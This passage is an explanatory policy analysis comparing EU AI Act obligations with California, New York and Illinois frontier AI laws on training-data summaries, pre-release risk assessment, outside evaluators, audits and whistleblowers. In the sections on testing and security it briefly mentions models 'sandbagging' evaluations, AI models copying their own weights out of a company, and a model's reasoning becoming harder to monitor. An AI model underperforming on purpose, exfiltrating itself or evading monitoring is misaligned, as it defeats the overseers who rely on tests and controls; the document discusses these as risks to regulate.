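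Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 in early August. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, including summaries from Meta and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. It also lists 46 models whose summaries the lab could not find, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

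That second list is preliminary and may be too long. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and if Sol comes from the same base model, one summary may be enough for both. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might also describe new releases as updates to benefit from the grace period for older models.

The published summaries are mostly vague. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for domains. Most named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

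The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries received C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. One summary from the French developer Pleias received A+ for both, and the summary for the Swiss public model Apertus received A and A+. The grades reflect the lab's reading of what the law requires, and a court might accept less. The high grades still show that a developer can fill in the form properly, although this is easier for one that built its model from open data and has few secrets to protect.

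Official checks on accuracy will be limited. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission does not plan to audit the training content itself. The Commission can act on a missing or inadequate summary, but the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. So far, a poor or missing summary has done little to prevent a model's release. If the lab's list is even roughly right, developers have launched dozens of models in Europe without a summary.

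### California's training-data law

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to describe their training data or adopt a copyright policy. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians.

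AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022 and has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it reaches far more developers than SB 53. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the twelve topics a summary has to address. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and the types and number of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
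- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not open-weight models in general. It sets no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law.

On paper, these topics are about as broad as those in the EU template. But California has no standard form, and developers have taken advantage of the words "high-level". The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic used broad descriptions and omitted details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

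OpenAI has published documents under both laws. The table compares Maynard's description of its EU summary for GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| | EU summary | California disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | GPT-5.5 | All of OpenAI's public generative AI systems in California |
| Amount of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual material together |
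| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, with a way for users to opt out |
| Dates | The template asks for a cut-off date | Collection began around 2018 and continues; first use in 2021 |

OpenAI's California disclosure is only a few paragraphs long and names no dataset, though in it OpenAI acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information. The 2021 date is odd because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020; perhaps the company counted only the systems that AB 2013 covers. The EU summary is more useful because it concerns a particular model, but a novelist couldn't tell from either document whether OpenAI had used her books.

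### xAI's court challenge

xAI sued California in December 2025, days before AB 2013's first deadline. In its complaint, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

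On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of AB 2013 while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strictly than political speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer what would limit the state's power to demand information. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the ruling will not settle the main constitutional questions.

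xAI's position in Europe sits awkwardly with its argument in California. It told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists an EU training summary for its Grok 4.5 model. xAI could answer that the EU summary reveals little, and the lab's C grade would support that. But then a similarly general summary should be safe to publish in California.

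Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for the company on appeal could invalidate disclosure laws beyond the one covering training data. SB 53 would be an obvious target because it also requires developers to publish information about their models.

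## What must be done before a frontier model is released

Before a company releases a frontier model in Europe, it must assess and reduce the risk that the model will cause large-scale harm. If the company has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, it has also agreed to hold the model back until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. California instead requires a large developer to publish its method for managing such risks and follow it.

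### Article 55 and the Code

The EU's requirements start from a short article of the AI Act that applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, set out in the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a provider has to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
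- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack

Article 55 does not define acceptable risk or set a deadline for the provider to finish the assessment. The Code's safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, describes a much more detailed process with deadlines.

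### The safety framework

A signatory first writes a safety framework for the whole company rather than a single model. In it, the company explains how it assesses risks, what level of risk it accepts and why, which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, and who is responsible for each task. It must also estimate when it will have a model at a higher level of risk than any of its current ones, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions.

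The company must approve the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the EU market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days, but doesn't have to reply before the launch.

The two-week rule is therefore not a waiting period, although it resembles one. It matters mainly the first time a company needs a framework, because the company can use the same framework for its next model. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests it is no longer adequate.

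### Identifying and testing the risks

For each model, the company lists possible systemic risks. The list always includes the four risks named in the Code: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. For every risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

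The company then needs criteria for deciding how much risk is too much. For the four named risks, the Code requires measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For example, a company might put a model that repeats textbook biology in its lowest tier, one that helps a novice through difficult laboratory work in the next, and one that helps an expert design a new pathogen in the highest. The company defines the tiers itself but must explain why they keep the risk acceptable.

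The company tests the model to find out which tier it has reached. A model often does better with extra tools, more computing power or further training, so a quick set of questions isn't enough, and the testers have to put in at least as much effort as the people likely to misuse the model. They also need suitable access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and have to guard against "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly in a test. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well.

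After the tests, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can express these estimates as probabilities and sums in euros, or as a label such as "moderate".

Even scoring a test involves judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card, or public safety document, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused to carry out a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI took the cautious approach and counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. A company that counted refusals as failures could put the same model in a lower tier, although that would be hard to reconcile with the Code's rule on bringing out a model's full abilities.

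### Safeguards and security

The company has to reduce any risk it finds unacceptable. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor what users ask and what the model answers. The safeguards must also withstand attempts to break them.

Another safeguard on the Code's list is to release a model in stages, beginning with vetted users. A developer that offers Europeans a model only through trusted access may therefore be keeping its commitments under the Code, so limited access doesn't by itself show that the developer is avoiding EU law.

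Safeguards on a company's own service are of little use if someone steals the model's weights and runs it elsewhere, so signatories have to choose which attackers they will defend against. At a minimum, they must defend against insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no initial access to the company. The Code counts AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company as insiders. The minimum doesn't name state-backed hackers, but the company has to consider any other attackers it expects.

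The Code's security measures include encrypting the weights, limiting and recording access to them, checking the backgrounds of staff, and running models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. A company can use different measures if they provide the same protection. It doesn't have to protect a model to this standard if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

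### The decision to proceed

The company compares the risk that remains after safeguards with its own criteria. It has to leave a safety margin because its tests may have missed one of the model's abilities and users may get around the safeguards. Signatories agree to continue developing, supplying or using the model only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise, they have to delay, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

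This commitment bears more directly on whether a model is released than any other commitment in the Code or any duty in the three state laws. Its weakness is that the company wrote the criteria. Martino Lena objects that many of the judgements behind a claim of safety look like technical findings, so outsiders have no clear way to challenge them. OpenAI also disclosed in its system card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard.

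A signatory must tell the AI Office about a change like this, because the Code lists less readable reasoning as an example of information the office needs. The office could then question the signatory's decision. But the Code sets no threshold at which a loss of monitoring becomes unacceptable, so the two sides could disagree about the outcome even if they agreed on every test result.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set a safe limit. Martino Lena largely accepts this. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make value judgements and require them to explain each judgement, without telling them what to decide.

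That would help outsiders compare companies, but the present system already limits a company's freedom to choose its own criteria. The company has to justify them to the AI Office, keep them up to the state of the art and make them measurable for the most serious risks. The regulator would at least be able to see a lenient standard, though the public often wouldn't.

### The model report

The company explains its decision in a confidential model report to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, the report has to include:

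- a description of the model, its training and the behaviour the company intends, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail
- all evaluation results that help explain the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
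- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason for not using one
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months

The report is due by the time the model reaches the EU market. A signatory can send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly provides an interim report. The interim report must contain the argument for releasing the model and any information about major changes in the wider risks. Even with the extension, the company must complete the full assessment and decide that the risk is acceptable before launch.

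If a planned change to a model would seriously weaken the original safety argument, the company must update both the assessment and the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

Under the Code, a company can do without outside evaluators and a public summary if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and must not raise a materially different risk scenario. This helps with a cheaper version of an existing model, but a new flagship would rarely qualify.

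### Companies that have not signed

Meta, which has not signed the Code, has to satisfy Article 55 in another way. The European Commission (2025) expects such companies to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these meet the Act's requirements. It suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

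Officials can therefore use the Code as the standard for comparison even when a company refuses to sign it. If a company has signed, the European Commission concentrates on whether it keeps its commitments, and may count those commitments in the company's favour when setting a fine.

Refusing to sign does affect the decision to proceed. Article 55 requires Meta to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but it doesn't expressly forbid releasing a model when the risk remains unacceptable. The wording leaves room for the Commission to argue that such a release breaks the duty to mitigate. It also leaves room for Meta to answer that it had reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could, and that legislators would have written a ban if they had wanted one.

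### The same release under the state laws

The state laws also first require a safety framework, but only from large frontier developers. Gluck lists ten topics that the framework must cover in California, including how the developer defines and tests for catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

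New York's list is almost the same, except that developers must describe how they "handle" these matters rather than how they "approach" them. METR reads New York's law as requiring more detail, while Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect.

A developer must publish its second document, the transparency report, by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer has to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card it would probably publish anyway.

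The state laws are vague about how much testing this takes. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any specific test. METR points out that an Illinois developer has to publish the results of the assessments its framework calls for, and infers that the developer must carry them out. Together, these readings mean a developer can't skip assessment but has wide freedom to choose the method. The states have no equivalent to the Code's rules on bringing out a model's full abilities or giving testers enough time.

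The table shows who sees each document.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who reads it | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under the Code | Signatories with a model that carries systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Nothing from the AI Office's copy |
| Model report under the Code | The same signatories | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Only what national security laws require it to withhold |
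| Safety framework under state law | Large frontier developers | The public | Trade secrets and details sensitive for cybersecurity or national security |
| Transparency report under state law | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | The public | The same details |

Under the Code, a signatory has to publish a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Californian developer that redacts its documents must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The state laws therefore give the public a firmer right to read some of a developer's documentation, although the AI Office gets a much fuller account of a model than any state does.

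### The developer's own promises

California law makes a developer's published framework binding. If a large developer breaks a promise in its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not generally prohibit a developer from releasing a model whose risk it considers unacceptable.

Californian law gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model capable of expert-level help with biological weapons unless a specified filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests, and another writes that it will "carefully consider" its test results. If both release such a model with a filter that blocks 90%, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The Code requires measurable criteria for this risk, so a signatory would find the second wording harder to defend to the AI Office.

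A developer in California can also change the promises in its framework without the state's agreement, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Signatories of the Code can change their frameworks too, but they must record what they changed and why, give the new text to the AI Office within five business days, and keep the framework state of the art.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the Californian approach. It argues that AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, and that legislators who fix detailed rules too early risk choosing the wrong ones. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that disclosure has limits and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" (California Legislature, 2025),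 but the law does not make due care a general duty.

The EU and state requirements can also reinforce each other. A company can write one framework for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), for instance, is a draft based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. If the company publishes its rule for stopping a release there, California can penalise it for breaking that rule, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise it to publish a less specific version.

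### New York's deleted ban

New York nearly went further than California. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

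That rule was stricter than the Code in one respect. A signatory of the Code applies criteria it wrote itself, whereas a New York court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own framework perfectly. The drawback is that a developer would have had to guess before launch which risks a court would later find unreasonable.

IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that industry groups, including the AI Alliance Association, argue that developers can't foresee every harmful use of a product. The groups also say that companies would probably not offer advanced models in New York under the bill. Critics of the AI Act make much the same prediction about Europe.

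The prediction was never tested, because Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban before it took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this perhaps the most significant change to the bill. In place of the ban, New York adopted California's transparency report and a registration scheme of its own. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

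### The disclosure statements

New York's registration scheme resembles the one in Illinois. Gluck explains that from January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three points of contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while the threshold for a publicly traded developer is 50%.

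The developer renews the statement every two years and whenever its ownership or other important details change. It also pays part of the cost of running the scheme. The state publishes the names of the companies that have filed. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that the responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the law, so the requirements could grow.

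Illinois asks for similar information every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its framework requirement takes effect a year after its disclosure requirement, so in 2027 a large developer will be registered with Illinois but won't have to give the state a safety plan.

Neither statement should delay a launch, because a company files it for itself rather than for each model. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day in both New York and Illinois. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

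### Whether EU law delays releases

The table gives the latest dates that would allow a signatory to launch a new flagship model everywhere on Monday 1 March 2027, assuming that it notified the Commission in time and that its evaluations take the 20 business days suggested in the Code.

| Date in 2027 | EU, under the Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Final evaluations begin | No set period for testing |
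| 15 February | The company has approved its safety framework | Framework already public in California and New York |
| 22 February | AI Office has the framework | – |
| 1 March | Assessment complete, model report sent, launch | Disclosure statements on file, transparency report published, launch |
| 22 March | Last day for a late model report | – |

Nothing in the EU column requires the company to launch later in Europe than in the United States. In practice, it would start testing earlier to leave time to add safeguards and make the decision. But it would also have to test the model before a US launch, unless it was willing to release it with very little idea of what the model could do.

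The argument that EU law delays releases rests on the amount of work it requires and on uncertainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code goes "far beyond current industry practices", and noted that companies have to follow its process before each new model and each significant update. Developers that release a new version every few months therefore have to do this work almost continuously.

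The deadlines also depend on the European launch date. If a company is racing a competitor in the United States and hasn't finished its model report, it can release the model there first and complete the European paperwork afterwards. Although EU law imposes no waiting period, it gives such a company a reason to launch later in Europe.

Legal caution may also delay a release. The Code repeatedly uses terms that are open to interpretation, such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "state of the art", and following it does not guarantee that the Commission will be satisfied. A company's lawyers may therefore want more time to study a model report that the AI Office could later use against the company. Companies outside the Code have even less guidance.

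The Commission seems to accept that compliance can affect when a model is released. In its guidelines, it encourages developers to work informally with the AI Office during training so that their models reach the market on time. It also promises particular consideration for companies that had no model with systemic risk on the EU market before August 2025.

The burden on smaller developers may grow. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with it, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the stricter duties for the most advanced ones. The Code allows small companies to write less detailed model reports, but they still have to do the assessment.

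However, companies can use most of the expensive work for both European and American launches. A model is as capable of helping with a cyberattack in Paris as in Chicago, so the same tests, safeguards and security can serve both. CSET was also writing before it knew how widely companies would adopt the Code. The leading American developers have since signed it, and those covered by SB 53 now have to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they launch in the US.

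The requirements that apply only in Europe are mainly the detailed report to the AI Office and the assessment of risks that the state laws leave out, such as harmful manipulation. A large company can do much of this work while it tests the model, and it can ask for three extra weeks to deliver the report. For a signatory that prepares properly, the process could delay a release by days or perhaps a few weeks, but hardly by several months. Caution could cause a longer delay, because it lasts until the company's managers are comfortable releasing the model.

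The decision to proceed is unlikely to explain a delay that affects only Europe. If a developer concluded that its model would give too much help to people building biological weapons, it would have little reason to sell it in the United States but withhold it from the EU, since an attacker could use it from either place. A developer that launches a model at home but holds it back in Europe has presumably accepted those risks already, so the delay is probably due to the paperwork, its lawyers' advice or some other law.

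## Outside evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

Developers carry out most of these assessments on their own models, and they profit if the results allow a launch. The Code of Practice therefore calls for outside evaluators to test the model. Illinois will instead require a yearly audit of whether the company followed its own procedures. California and New York only require developers to disclose how much they involved outsiders. Regulators also depend on employees who report problems, and the four laws protect those employees to very different degrees.

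### Outside tests under the Code

A signatory of the Code's safety chapter must let independent outsiders test its model, in addition to its own staff's tests. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, this applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company might use one organisation for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential business information they need to access. METR says a developer should bring in outsiders for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for its most capable ones.

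Developers used outside evaluators before the Code existed, but often gave them limited access. A tester who can only type questions into a finished chatbot mostly learns how well its safeguards work. Testing what the model could do without them requires a version that doesn't refuse requests. Signatories agree to provide the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, along with the model's written reasoning and data on its internal calculations. Evaluators should also get the system prompt, relevant training data, earlier test results, and enough computing power to repeat a test that failed because of a software bug.

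The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could learn what is in the test and train the model to pass.

The Code recommends at least 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods, which METR interprets as access before the model's release. The figure is an example of adequate time, not a fixed minimum, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test. Outside evaluators can work at the same time as the company's own staff, so they needn't add 20 business days to the schedule.

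Finding evaluators may take longer. The Code suggests a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days, so a company that started searching only when its model was ready could need eight weeks for the search and the tests. If it searches early and still finds nobody qualified, it can release the model without an outside evaluation. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which can make the release harder to justify.

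The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Under the second option, a company can compare a new model with an old one that no outsider ever tested. The company must still know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

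The exception also applies to each risk separately. A new model that is better at hacking than its predecessor but no better at biology would need outside evaluators for cyber offence but might not need them for biological weapons.

The developer chooses its evaluators and can release a model even if they have doubts. But it must normally include their reports in the file it sends to the AI Office, so a developer that ignored a serious warning would have to explain its decision to the regulator. The AI Office can also carry out its own evaluations.

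### Disclosure in California and New York

California and New York don't require outside testing of models. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and summarise in its transparency report how far they were involved. A developer that used no third parties could comply by disclosing that.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required much more disclosure. According to *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to publish the results of outside assessments. They would also have had to disclose how much access the assessors had and for how long, whether the assessors were independent, and whether the developer had restricted what the assessors could tell the public or the government.

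Suppose one developer gives an evaluator four weeks with an unrestricted version of its model, and another gives an evaluator two days with the public version. Under the final law, both could report in a sentence or two that an outside organisation tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and a reader might not be able to tell which test was more informative.

### How the audit requirements disappeared

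California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards. The expert group he then appointed called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare" in its final report, as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

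SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The committee added one that would require large developers to have an outside firm check each year whether they were following their own safety protocols. The audits would start in 2030 to give what the committee called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The committee approved the bill 9–0 despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

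The requirement lasted less than two months. Legislators removed it and several other provisions in the amendments of 5 September "to address opposition concerns", according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

As introduced, New York's RAISE Act also had an audit requirement. Large developers would have had to hire third parties to verify their compliance and to report every year to the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, written after the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, lists the audit and the whistleblower protections among the bill's four main requirements, but explains that legislators had already removed both. The audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness.

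Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead attributes the removal to the later amendments that aligned the law with California's. MultiState's date is more likely to be right, because MultiState described the change months before Governor Hochul negotiated those amendments.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois legislators then passed the kind of audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the state senate and 110–0 in the house in May 2026. Eight months earlier, California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement that would have started two years later than Illinois's.

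Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days to do so. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

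The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. It can impose strict conditions to protect its secrets, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes or copies.

The auditor then writes a signed report that covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
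- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the auditor's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted version online. It also sends the redacted version to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. These officials can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Illinois officials so have no clear right to see the whole report, while the AI Office receives model reports with almost no redactions.

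The audit covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit too broadly, as covering compliance with the law's obligations in general.

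Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could also mislead. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, and METR points out that the law does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

For the developer whose framework promises a filter that blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests about biological weapons, the auditor would check whether the company tested the filter, whether it reached 99%, and whether the company published a summary of the results. If the filter blocked only 90%, the auditor would have to describe the deviation. But the auditor wouldn't have to ask whether 99% is enough, repeat the tests, or look for dangers that the framework leaves out, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

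A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, but it could still give the attorney general evidence that a company broke its framework, which does carry a penalty. The audit doesn't affect when a model is released, because the auditor reviews the company's conduct over time and doesn't approve launches.

### Whether audits are worth their cost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued against audits while New York's bill awaited the governor's signature. In CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), Downey and Sepe write that an audit requirement "would create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". They add that even the EU doesn't require audits, and that the Code allows companies to choose internal assessments over external ones.

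The external evaluations in the Code aren't compliance audits, but signatories can't skip them at will. A signatory can do so only if its model counts as "similarly safe" under the Code, or if it has searched for outside evaluators and found none.

The cost argument is weak for companies of this size, because even a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. The safety argument is more serious. If auditors check a company's conduct against its promises, the company has another reason to promise little, and a clean report on a vague framework might reassure people more than it should.

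A company's promise means little if nobody can check whether the company kept it. California can fine a developer for violating its own published framework, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Regular audits would give the state information that doesn't depend on a leak or an accident.

*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and colleagues published with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, argues more broadly for outside checks. It says SB 53 enables government bodies to verify companies' claims about their precautions, and concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organisations able to do the checking. Better evidence would also help other governments, many of which will want to know that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow its release.

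"Trust but verify" is a generous description of SB 53. The state receives documents and can sue over false ones, but the law doesn't require anyone outside a company to test its models or inspect its records. The recommendation to build capacity is more persuasive, and it applies whichever kind of check a government prefers. The Code's evaluations and the Illinois audits both need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that make them.

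### Whether qualified auditors exist

Some organisations, such as METR, can already test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Compliance auditing is different because it requires both a systematic examination of records and internal controls, which accounting firms know how to do, and enough technical knowledge to recognise an inadequate safety test. Few organisations are likely to have both skills. The Illinois law allows for this by accepting auditors who hire or contract with technical experts, so an accounting firm could work with a group of AI researchers.

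In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes these organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum. They might therefore examine safety itself, which the Illinois auditors don't have to do.

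Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. OpenAI called the new laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits. She also warned that safety audits work best when there are defined expectations to check against, which hardly exist for frontier models.

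Some people could do the work, but they are not yet an established profession with agreed standards and a record that outsiders can judge. California's committee thought the industry needed until 2030. Illinois has given it until 2028, and Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify possible auditors before then, while Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit. The small number of companies makes the deadline more realistic. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of developers these laws govern. Even if several others also need an audit, a modest number of competent teams could do the first year's audits.

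### Who can blow the whistle

Auditors see what a company shows them, and evaluators usually see one model for a few weeks. Employees can notice problems that both would miss, but they risk their jobs if they report them. The table compares whistleblower protections, mostly as METR describes them.

| Law | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees with contracts under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Competent authorities, including the AI Office |
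| California SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| California's general law | All employees based in the state | Violations of any state or federal law | Government or law enforcement agencies, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
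| Illinois SB 315 | The same group as in SB 53 | The same kind of danger, or a violation of SB 315 | The same recipients, plus the state's emergency management agency |

New York is missing from the table because its legislature removed both the whistleblower protections and the audit requirement from the RAISE Act. Employees there have to rely on general labour law. Illinois protects more than the table shows, because SB 315 also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of any violation. The amendment doesn't limit who may receive the report, and METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press.

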